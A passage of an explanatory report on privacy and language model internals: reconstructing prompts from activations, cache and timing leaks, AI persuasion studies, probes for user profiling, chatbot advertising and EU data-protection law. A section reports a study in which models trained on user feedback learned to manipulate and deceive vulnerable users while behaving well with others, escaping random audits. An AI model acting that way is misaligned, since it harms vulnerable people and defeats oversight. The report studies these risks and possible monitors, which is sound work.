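The activations then contain everything in the text, so for a given model the data-processing inequality becomes an equality. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on each of several models and found no pair with identical activations. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations. In a test on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token and took an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

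The algorithm needs the weights and the activations at every token of one layer. The proof implies that the last token's activations would be enough in principle, but the study gives no efficient way to use them alone. Larger models also take longer. Prompts of 10 tokens took about nine minutes each with Llama 3.1 8B. At the same rate per token, Dong and colleagues' 4,112-token prompt would take more than two and a half days on a single graphics processor.

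The proof also treats activations as exact numbers, whereas computers round them. If a model stores 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each for the last token, those numbers can take at most 2^65,536 combinations of values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds this limit once prompts are longer than about 3,900 tokens, so some prompts must share the same activations. Nearly all of those prompts would be gibberish, so the limit may hardly matter in practice. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers are invertible in the strict mathematical sense only when the possible inputs are restricted. Restricting them to text is reasonable here because users type text.

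Activations can contain all the information in the text in a form that a probe can't easily read, so poor probe scores, like those on PRISM conversations, don't show that the activations have lost any of it.

### Defences against reconstruction

Dong and colleagues tested ways for a user's machine to disguise activations before sending them to the host. They tested the disguises on mental-health messages using the translating model, and measured how much the disguises lowered Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%.

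| Defence | Effect on the model's MMLU score | Effect on reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights with less precision (4 or 8 bits) | Little or none | Almost none |
| Setting at least 70% of the activations to zero | Close to guessing | Similarity to the original still above 70 out of 100 |
| Adding moderate noise to the input | Below 40% | Almost none |
| Adding strong noise to the input | Close to guessing | Prevented |
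| Differential privacy, weak setting (ε = 5,000) | Mild drop | Almost none |

Every defence that stopped the translating model also made Llama nearly useless. Lower precision didn't stop Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm either. It recovered every token in their test on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights. The differential-privacy setting of ε = 5,000 offers almost no formal protection, because privacy weakens as ε grows and 5,000 is very large.

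The similarity score may understate the protection from one of these defences, setting most of the activations to zero. The score measures closeness in meaning, and elsewhere in the same study a similarity of 72 came with an F1 of 43, and a similarity of 62 with an F1 of 17. Under this defence, the host may therefore recover the subject of a message but not its wording. If the message is about someone's mental health, however, the subject could be the most sensitive part.

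Adding noise worked better against the attack that uses the weights. Even the weakest differential-privacy setting stopped it from recovering anything meaningful. But Dong and colleagues expect that attackers could learn to remove the noise first, so they recommend protecting the whole computation with processors that keep data confidential from the machine's operator. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data, would also work in principle but is still far too slow.

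### Leaks from stored keys and values

Activations can also leak to people who shouldn't have them. While a model writes a reply, the server stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. According to *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), someone who intercepts this cache can reconstruct the user's input in three ways, one using the model's weights and another a local copy of the model. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes KV-Cloak, a defence from the same research that reversibly scrambles the cache. Its developers report that it turns reconstructions into random noise with almost no loss of accuracy or speed.

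A shared cache can leak information even to customers who cannot see it. Some services save time by reusing one user's stored keys and values when another user sends the same text. *CachePrune* (2026) describes how the faster response can reveal that someone else has sent a particular passage. The customer has to guess the passage first, so a standard form with one unknown entry is probably at more risk than a free-form conversation.

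Giving each user a separate cache prevents this but slows the service down. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that separate caches increased the wait for the first token by 2–9% with Llama 2 13B and by 8–39% with Llama 2 70B. The paper proposes SafeKV, which shares only the entries that software classifies as not private. SafeKV would still share any private passage that the software fails to recognize.

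### The provider, the host and the outsider

A provider has the text, the weights and the activations, so a probe tells it little about a user that it couldn't learn by having a language model read the conversation. A rule that banned probes but allowed profiling by a language model would protect users very little. Probes add to the risk mainly because they take little compute, which could make it practical to profile every user after every message. They can also provide evidence of what the model assumes about the user, which the text can't, and this evidence is useful mainly to the user and to auditors.

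A provider that deleted the text of a conversation but kept its cache, or the activations from every token, would in effect still have the conversation, because it could use the model's weights to reconstruct the text. A stored probe reading such as "female, 80%" reveals far less, because nobody can reconstruct a message from it.

The argument fails for a host that sees only activations, because the host doesn't have the text. If it has the model's weights, users should assume that it can read their messages. If it doesn't, the risk depends on whether it can collect enough activations from similar texts. A defence that keeps the host from recovering the wording could still let it infer a user's age or illness with a probe. Dong and colleagues note that recovering the text is harder than inferring an attribute, but they measured only how much text could be recovered.

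An outsider with only API access can't read the model's activations, but rarely needs to. If they have someone's posts or a leaked transcript, they can ask a language model about the author, or run the text through an open-weight model and probe its activations. Keeping a commercial model's internals secret doesn't prevent this. It does help protect memorized facts that the model won't output, because those may exist only in its weights. The outsider should have no access to other users' conversations. The provider can close the timing leak by not sharing caches between users, although this makes replies slower.

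## Profiling and targeted persuasion

If probes make it easy to profile every user, a provider could use the profiles to sell things or change users' minds, as some participants in the TalkTuner study feared. Reading activations adds to this risk only if chatbots can persuade people, tailored messages are more persuasive, and profiles read from activations work better than profiles drawn from the text. The evidence that chatbots can persuade people is strong, but tailoring seems to add little on average. Nobody appears to have tested whether profiles read from activations make messages more persuasive.

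### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models from four companies with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

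| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. Many then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. After coaching, their effect was 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's.

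The AI lost its lead and only tied with the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. These limits cut its messages from 294 words sent in under a second to about 55 words sent after a minute and a half, and cut the checkable claims in its conversations from 37 to about 12. Across all the conditions, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion (R² = 0.89). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up.

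In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. Changing people's opinions doesn't necessarily change their actions, though. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the effects of AI conversations on support for a petition were uncorrelated with their effects on whether people signed it.

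Most of the change in attitudes had also faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. By then, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations. Participants were also paid to take part, and few people would volunteer for a 14-minute political argument with a chatbot.

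An earlier review, *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), seems to contradict these results. It combined seven studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. But its search ended in May 2025, and 7 of its 12 comparisons used a single message instead of a conversation, which gives a model less chance to supply facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that the review doesn't cover. In these, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

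### What personal data adds

The same 2025 experiments are the largest test of tailoring. They involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, and Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data:

- They put the person's initial opinion, and the reasons the person had given for it, in the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further facts, including age, gender, education, party and trust in AI.
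- They trained a second model to predict which of 12 or 20 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and gave it the same facts about the person.

On average, personal data made the models 0.43 points more persuasive (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than one point in any study. The conversations shifted opinions by about 9 points overall, so tailoring accounted for roughly a twentieth of the effect. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over telling it to be persuasive.

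A smaller experiment is often cited as evidence that tailoring is powerful. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers measured the odds that a person agreed more with the opponent's side after the debate, and compared each type of opponent with humans who had no personal data.

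| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat the human opponents, but testing whether the data made the difference requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. Dividing the odds with the data by the odds without it gives 1.81/1.22 ≈ 1.49, an increase of 49%, with an interval from −3% to +128%. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues changed the P value to 0.07 in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error, and they now say that this comparison alone can't establish that personalization helped.

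The two estimates are closer than they look. A 49% increase in the odds would raise a 30% chance of reaching some level of agreement to 39%, which is a large effect, but it is measured on a different scale from the 0.43 points out of 100. Each GPT-4 condition also had only 150 debates, and the interval is so wide that the true benefit could be large, tiny or slightly negative. The debates therefore don't contradict the larger study.

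The difference could also be real and come from the studies' designs. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Choosing an argument that suits the listener may matter more in so little space, because a model that makes 20 or 30 claims is likely to include a suitable one anyway. In a longer conversation, people also explain their objections, so a model without a profile can still adapt to them. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying both the length of the replies and the personal data.

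Results also depend on the kind of tailoring and the measure of success. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026) tested 407 people on a fictional scenario they had no prior opinions about. Framing the message around a person's interests and background made it less persuasive, and so did a warm tone, although the two worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work in which people found personalized ChatGPT messages more persuasive and were willing to pay more. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), however, cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how much they donated. People's opinions of a message are therefore a poor measure of its effect on what they do.

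An average of 0.43 points is also consistent with large effects on a few people. The average would be about the same if tailoring moved 2% of people by 21 points and had no effect on anyone else. The small average is therefore reassuring about mass persuasion, but much less so about people who are unusually easy to influence.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

A model can learn to single out such people without anyone building a profile of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning to get positive feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who responded well to such tactics. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately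 with the rest.

This makes the problem hard to notice. Someone who checked 100 random conversations would expect to see two vulnerable users, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none. Average satisfaction ratings wouldn't reveal it either, because the manipulated users give good ratings.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to target vulnerable users if the conversation contains some sign of their vulnerability and training rewards the model for acting on it. This doesn't require a probe, an advertiser or a stored profile, so a rule against reading activations wouldn't prevent it. Changing what the training rewards might. However, the users were simulated, and their vulnerability may have been easier to spot than a real person's.

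### Tailoring from activations

No published experiment appears to have given a persuader a readout from activations and measured the effect on real people. The closest work uses text or simulated people. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) describes a persuasive agent that infers a person's beliefs, desires and intentions from the dialogue, then uses them to choose its next strategy. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) builds profiles from people's old Reddit posts to predict which comment will change their view.

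*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) comes closer to reading a model's internals. A language model plays the person being persuaded. After each of its replies, the software copies the conversation and adds three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the persuader is addressing its concerns. The software reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no", averages them into a score, and discards the copy, so the persuader never sees the questions. But these are token probabilities that the model being persuaded produces about itself. A company can't take such a reading from a human customer and can only read what its own model has inferred about them.

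Putting attributes read from a persuading model's activations into its prompt would probably add little benefit. In the largest study, even an explicit list of facts about the person added only 0.43 points. The model may also already be using an attribute that a probe detects, such as the user's age, so repeating it in the prompt may add nothing. A readout would be more useful if the model had inferred something but ignored it in its replies, or if the company passed the readout to a salesperson or another model.

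A direct test would randomly assign people to a persuader with no profile, a profile drawn from the text, or a profile drawn from activations. It would have to be very large. An experiment like that of Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) would need about twice as many conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the 0.43 points.

### Following persuasion during a dialogue

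Probes might also help a persuader tell whether an argument is working. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained linear probes on Llama 3.2 3B. After each turn of a dialogue, the probes estimated whether the listener had been persuaded, the listener's "Big Five" personality traits (which include extraversion and neuroticism), and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. GPT-4o wrote the training dialogues, about 100 for each category.

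In dialogues between language models, the probe for persuasion perfectly separated successful from unsuccessful dialogues by the second-last turn. In dialogues where one person asked another to donate to charity, it did best around the middle, when people tended to make up their minds, and worse during greetings and goodbyes.

Individual examples show both the promise and the errors of probing. In one failed attempt at persuasion, the probe's estimated probability of success dropped sharply when the listener said "I just can't see doing that", then rose again at "Have a nice day!", apparently because the probe treated politeness as agreement. In another dialogue, the agreeableness reading fell when the listener asked a clarifying question.

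Word counts might also detect a refusal that plain, so these examples don't show that activations reveal more than the text. Most of the original dialogues were successful, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 produce more unsuccessful ones. A probe could therefore also score well partly by recognizing GPT-4.1's style. The probes did about as well as prompting a language model, and sometimes better, with much less computation once the activations were available.

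Llama processed finished transcripts and took no part in the conversations. The readings suggested, for example, that some strategies work better on extraverts, but the researchers didn't use the readings to guide a conversation. A persuader could abandon an argument whenever the reading fell, and a provider could use the same signal to detect that its chatbot was pressing someone who had already said no.

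### What OpenAI and Meta say they use

OpenAI chooses the advertisements in ChatGPT by their expected relevance and outcomes. It says it considers the subject and intent of the current conversation, the advertisement's content, and the advertiser's hints and targeting choices. If the user has personalization switched on, it also uses "select signals" from the rest of their ChatGPT use. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* also mentions past chats and past interactions with advertisements. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and can't see users' chats, memories or personal details.

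OpenAI says that advertisements in ChatGPT are labelled and separate from the answers, and do not influence them. If so, the persuasion experiments provide little evidence about ChatGPT's advertising, because they measured what happens when the chatbot itself argues for something. They would be directly relevant if an advertiser could pay to influence the answers.

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its chatbot, Meta AI, to personalize content and advertisements. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), a record of changes to Facebook's privacy policy, lists prompts, replies, requested actions and feedback among the information collected. MacRumors (2025) reports that the only way to opt out is not to use the chatbot, and that the change didn't apply in the EU or the UK.

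Meta says it doesn't use certain sensitive topics to target advertisements. MacRumors lists sexual orientation, political views, health and ethnic origin among them, but not age, gender or income. The privacy group EPIC objected to the whole practice. Its *Letter calling for FTC oversight*, addressed to the US consumer-protection agency, argues that chatbot conversations are much more sensitive than ordinary data about online behaviour because they can reveal relationships, mental health concerns and political views.

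OpenAI and Meta describe using signals from conversations, advertisements and people's use of their products. Neither company says it reads any of these signals from activations. OpenAI's vague phrase "select signals" isn't evidence that it uses probes for advertising, and the text of a conversation is enough for the kind of matching both companies describe.

### Protecting minors and vulnerable users

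Companies also profile users to protect them. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which accounts belong to people under 18 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists behavioural and account signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. A probe on a single conversation could not access most of these, though it could use the wording of the messages.

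If the system classifies a user as someone who may be under 18, it moves the account to a version of ChatGPT with extra protections. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that adults can remove these protections by verifying their age. This option matters because even a good classifier makes many mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 accounts belong to minors, and the system flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It would flag 900 minors and 450 adults, so a third of the flagged users would be adults who had to prove their age or accept the restrictions.

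A probe for age could in principle do the same job during a conversation, including for someone using a parent's account. But the high scores for age come from role-played conversations, and probes did far worse on real ones. Reading danger from the model's internals could also flag an at-risk user who sounds cheerful, as in the Tylenol example. The provider would need to keep any list of such users away from the system that chooses advertisements.

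Detecting a manipulative reply is harder because persuasion isn't always manipulation. Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest probes for manipulation as future work, and a probe that recognizes emotional appeals would be a start. But it would miss a long list of false claims delivered in a neutral tone, which the persuasion experiments suggest could work better than an emotional appeal. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) told a version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. To catch this kind of manipulation, a monitor would have to check whether the claims are true.

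A monitor could learn more from activations than from the text when a model treats only some users badly. Each reply from a model like those Williams and Carroll trained might look harmless to a reader who doesn't know why the model gave it. But the model has to distinguish vulnerable users from the others somehow, and a probe might detect that distinction before the model acts on it. Researchers could test this by training such a model and comparing its activations for the two groups.

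## How data protection law treats inferred and memorized personal data

A company that uses probes to infer its users' attributes is processing information about people, whether it does so to protect them or to sell them things. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. No EU court appears to have ruled on a language model's activations, so applying existing judgments to them involves some guesswork.

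### Whether an inference is personal data

The closest precedent is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), in which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that opinions and assessments are personal data if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, had asked for his marked script from an exam he had failed four times. The examining body refused, and the Irish data protection authority sided with it. The CJEU disagreed, ruling that both Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments were personal data.

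A probe reading of "low income, 70%" is much like an examiner's comment, since both are assessments of one person. The best counterargument comes from an earlier case, *YS and Others* (2014), in which people applying for residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis in their files. The CJEU held that the facts about them were personal data but the analysis was not. A provider could argue that activations, like the legal analysis, are only intermediate steps toward an answer. This argument is more plausible for raw activations than for a probe reading, which is a conclusion about the user.

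Some inferences get stronger protection. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of data that reveal things like ethnic origin, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names, which can reveal sexual orientation. According to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the ruling extends article 9 to any data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information". In later cases, the CJEU added that the information doesn't have to be correct (*Meta Platforms*, 2023) and that a probable link to the person can be enough (*Lindenapotheke*, 2024).

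Income, age and gender aren't on the GDPR's article 9 list, so "low income" is ordinary personal data. Article 9 would cover a reading of a user's race or religion, even at 70% probability and even if wrong. Read literally, the CJEU's judgments would make a great many chatbot conversations sensitive, because a language model can infer so much from ordinary text. The court hasn't said how weak a clue can be before article 9 stops applying.

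A provider might run an income probe on a logged-in user's message and discard the result within a fraction of a second. The GDPR's definition of processing has no minimum duration. In *Bridges* (2019), the High Court of England and Wales held that police facial recognition interfered with people's privacy even though the software discarded most of their data almost instantly and no officer saw it. That judgment doesn't bind EU courts, but it suggests that the probe's result is personal data even if it exists only briefly.

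If nobody runs a probe, "low income" exists only as a pattern in thousands of numbers. The activations are probably personal data anyway, because they encode the user's message and the provider knows who sent it. It is less clear whether the law would recognize a separate inference about income. Nobody has used the pattern to assess the user, so it isn't linked to them by purpose. It could be linked to them by effect if the model relies on it, for example by leaving direct flights out of its suggestions. Answering the legal question would then require causal tests of whether the model uses the pattern, which researchers find hard to carry out.

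| Form of "low income" | Personal data? | What the user could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the activations, no probe | The activations probably are; a separate inference is doubtful | Very little once the activations are gone |
| Probe reading, discarded at once | Probably, while it exists | General information about the profiling |
| Probe reading in a log | Yes | A copy, and correction or deletion in some cases |
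| Probe reading on a dashboard | Yes | The reading itself, with the same rights if the provider keeps it |

Whether data is personal also depends on who holds it. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, put its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) out for consultation. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that under this draft, which follows the CJEU's judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. A host in split inference might therefore claim that the activations it receives are anonymous, but that claim looks weak if the host has the model's weights and can reconstruct messages in which people give their names.

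### Access, correction and explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain a copy of the personal data that a company is processing about them. This would include a logged probe reading of what a model inferred about a user. But the GDPR's preamble says companies shouldn't keep data only to answer possible requests, and article 15 doesn't explicitly require a provider to run a probe when a user asks. A user can therefore see the inference only if the provider recorded it.

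Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data. In *Nowak*, the CJEU judged accuracy by the purpose of the data. A wrong exam answer isn't an inaccuracy, because the script is meant to show what the candidate knew. But an examiner's comments would be inaccurate if they failed to record the examiner's actual assessment.

A log entry for the male nurse in the earlier example might read "woman, 80%". If the provider uses the entry to choose his advertisements, it is inaccurate. If its purpose is to record how the model classified him, it may be accurate even though the classification was wrong. But if the model had classified him as a man and the probe misread it, the entry would be inaccurate for that purpose too, and he could have a right to correction.

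The provider could also reply that "80%" was never a claim that he is a woman. The EU authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) discuss a similar case, in which a medical practice's software puts a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily wrong if the patient never falls ill, but the patient can still add a statement to the record. Gender is different because the user already knows his own. In *Deldits* (2025), the CJEU held that Hungary's asylum authority had to correct a refugee's recorded gender and couldn't demand proof of surgery first.

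If a model wrongly infers that a male user is a woman, correcting the activations is harder than correcting a log. The provider could delete the stored activations, but the model would compute new ones from the same cues at his next message. The provider could steer the activations towards "man", but steering might also introduce a mistake about his income. A note that the user is a man would last longer, but the provider would then be storing another fact about him. He might prefer to use article 21 of the GDPR, which lets people object to some kinds of processing, and ask the provider to stop inferring his gender altogether.

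The GDPR requires explanations mainly for serious automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit. Rejecting a job application without human involvement would probably qualify, but suggesting a blouse would not. Article 15 entitles people affected by such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

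The CJEU explained what this means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU held that she was entitled to know which of her data the system had used and how, in terms she could understand. Giving her a formula wouldn't be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it has to give them to the authority or court, which decides what she can see.

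For a language model, a list of probe coefficients would fail this test. The model's written reasoning would be easy to understand but could leave out the real cause, as Claude 4 Sonnet's did in the hiring experiment. The best available explanation may come from changing one detail in the application, running the model again many times and reporting how often the decision changes. That would meet the CJEU's suggestion fairly directly, without interpreting the activations.

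### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would have narrowed the GDPR's definition of personal data by stating that information isn't necessarily personal for one organization just because another could identify the person. The member states opposed this change, and the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) keeps the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

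Their text adds an article 25a on pseudonymized data, which identify people by something like a user number instead of a name. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), such data would remain personal for the company that collected them and its contractors, but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone. The privacy group noyb warns in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* that user IDs and tracking IDs would regularly fall outside the GDPR. On Lewis Silkin's reading, a chatbot provider's own log of "user 4817, low income" would stay covered, but it would be more likely to lose that protection once the provider passed it to someone else.

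The Paypers also describes a new article 88bis, under which companies that use or train AI would generally be presumed to have a legitimate interest in processing personal data, so they wouldn't need consent. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and activist, says this could legalize personalized advertising that is unlawful today, as long as the company uses AI for it. The text refers to people's right to object, but critics reply that this right already exists.

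Access rights may also weaken. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on a study by Ponce Del Castillo and Le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute, warns that the package could let companies refuse requests made to gather evidence for a dispute. In 2023, drivers used the GDPR to obtain an Amsterdam court order requiring Uber and Ola to give them data about how the companies' systems managed them. Someone who suspects that a chatbot recommends lower salaries to women might need the same right. The member states' version seems narrower, since Lewis Silkin's example is a person who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm.

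None of this was law in November 2026. The European Parliament was still working on its position, and the final wording depended on negotiations between the Parliament, the member states and the Commission.

### Whether a trained model is personal data

A model may have memorized a woman's phone number. If the model's weights count as her personal data, a company that downloads the model is processing her data too, and she could ask for the number to be deleted from the model itself.

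Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models don't contain personal data. The authority reasoned that a model breaks its training text into tokens and keeps only the statistical relations between them, and that no token identifies anybody. It added that a true output about a person could be coincidence, and that extraction attacks may take disproportionate effort. On this view, people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself, and unlawful training wouldn't make it unlawful to use the model afterwards.

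The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) followed in December and rejected a single answer for all models. It treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting those data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant, given all the means reasonably likely to be used. Authorities have to decide case by case, and the evidence can include how well the model resists membership inference, extraction and reconstruction attacks.

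The Hamburg argument about tokens is too broad. A compressed file doesn't contain a readable phone number either, but nobody would call it anonymous if ordinary software could restore the number. Coincidence could plausibly explain why a model outputs a common first name, but not why it outputs seven unpredictable digits. The argument about effort is stronger and is close to the EDPB's own test. Hamburg and the EDPB disagree mostly about whether one answer can hold for every language model. Some fine-tuned models leak much more than models trained once on web pages, so a case-by-case approach fits the evidence better.

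Under the EDPB's test, a model could stop being anonymous without any change to its weights. Personal data that only someone with white-box access could extract might come within reach once the provider publishes the weights. The opinion also gives no figure for an "insignificant" likelihood of extraction, so a developer with test results may still not know whether its model counts as anonymous.

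The woman might get a similar result under either view, at least at first. Her number is personal data when it appears in a reply, so she could ask the provider to block it. Under the EDPB's approach, she could also argue that the provider should remove it from the weights, though current editing methods often leave another way to reach it. The opinion doesn't help a user who objects to an inference, because it doesn't cover profiling, automated decisions or sensitive data, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

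California's legislature has addressed both questions more directly. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences or attitudes. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see even inferences that the business generated itself. A logged inference that a user has a low income would clearly qualify. A reading that the software discards at once may not, because it creates no profile, so the GDPR probably covers more cases here. An amendment in force since January 2025 adds that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. That is close to the EDPB's position and hard to reconcile with Hamburg's.

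### Manipulation and emotion recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates what AI systems do, whether or not they process personal data. Since February 2025, article 5 has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, where significant harm is likely.

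Using an income probe to find desperate people and sell them ruinous loans could fall under the second ban. The Commission's guidelines on article 5 (2025) give a similar example that uses postcodes instead of a probe. Ordinary tailored advertising would mostly fall outside the ban, since it rarely causes significant harm. Both bans apply to a system's effects as well as its objectives, so a provider couldn't defend itself by saying that its model had learned on its own to target vulnerable users. But the second ban covers only a short list of vulnerabilities, so a user who is merely lonely or easily flattered might have to rely on the first, which requires a manipulative or deceptive technique.

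The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data about physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or voice. Anyone who uses such a system on people has to tell them, and article 5 bans inferring emotions at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons. The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission interprets it in its guidelines as covering only emotions inferred from such data. Under that interpretation, the ban covers inferring emotion from how a person types but not sentiment analysis of written text.

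An employer could therefore run a probe for sadness on its staff's typed chatbot messages without breaking this ban, but not on their voices. If a model handles both speech and text, the probe might even read the same direction in its activations in both cases. The definition fits language models badly, because their users put their feelings into words. It made sense for cameras that were supposed to read faces, which were the main worry when the EU drafted the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) says the simplification measures Parliament approved in June 2026 keep the Act's main provisions.

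The GDPR still applies to the typed messages. The employer would need a legal basis for reading its employees' moods, and if the readings indicated depression, they would be health data under Article 9.
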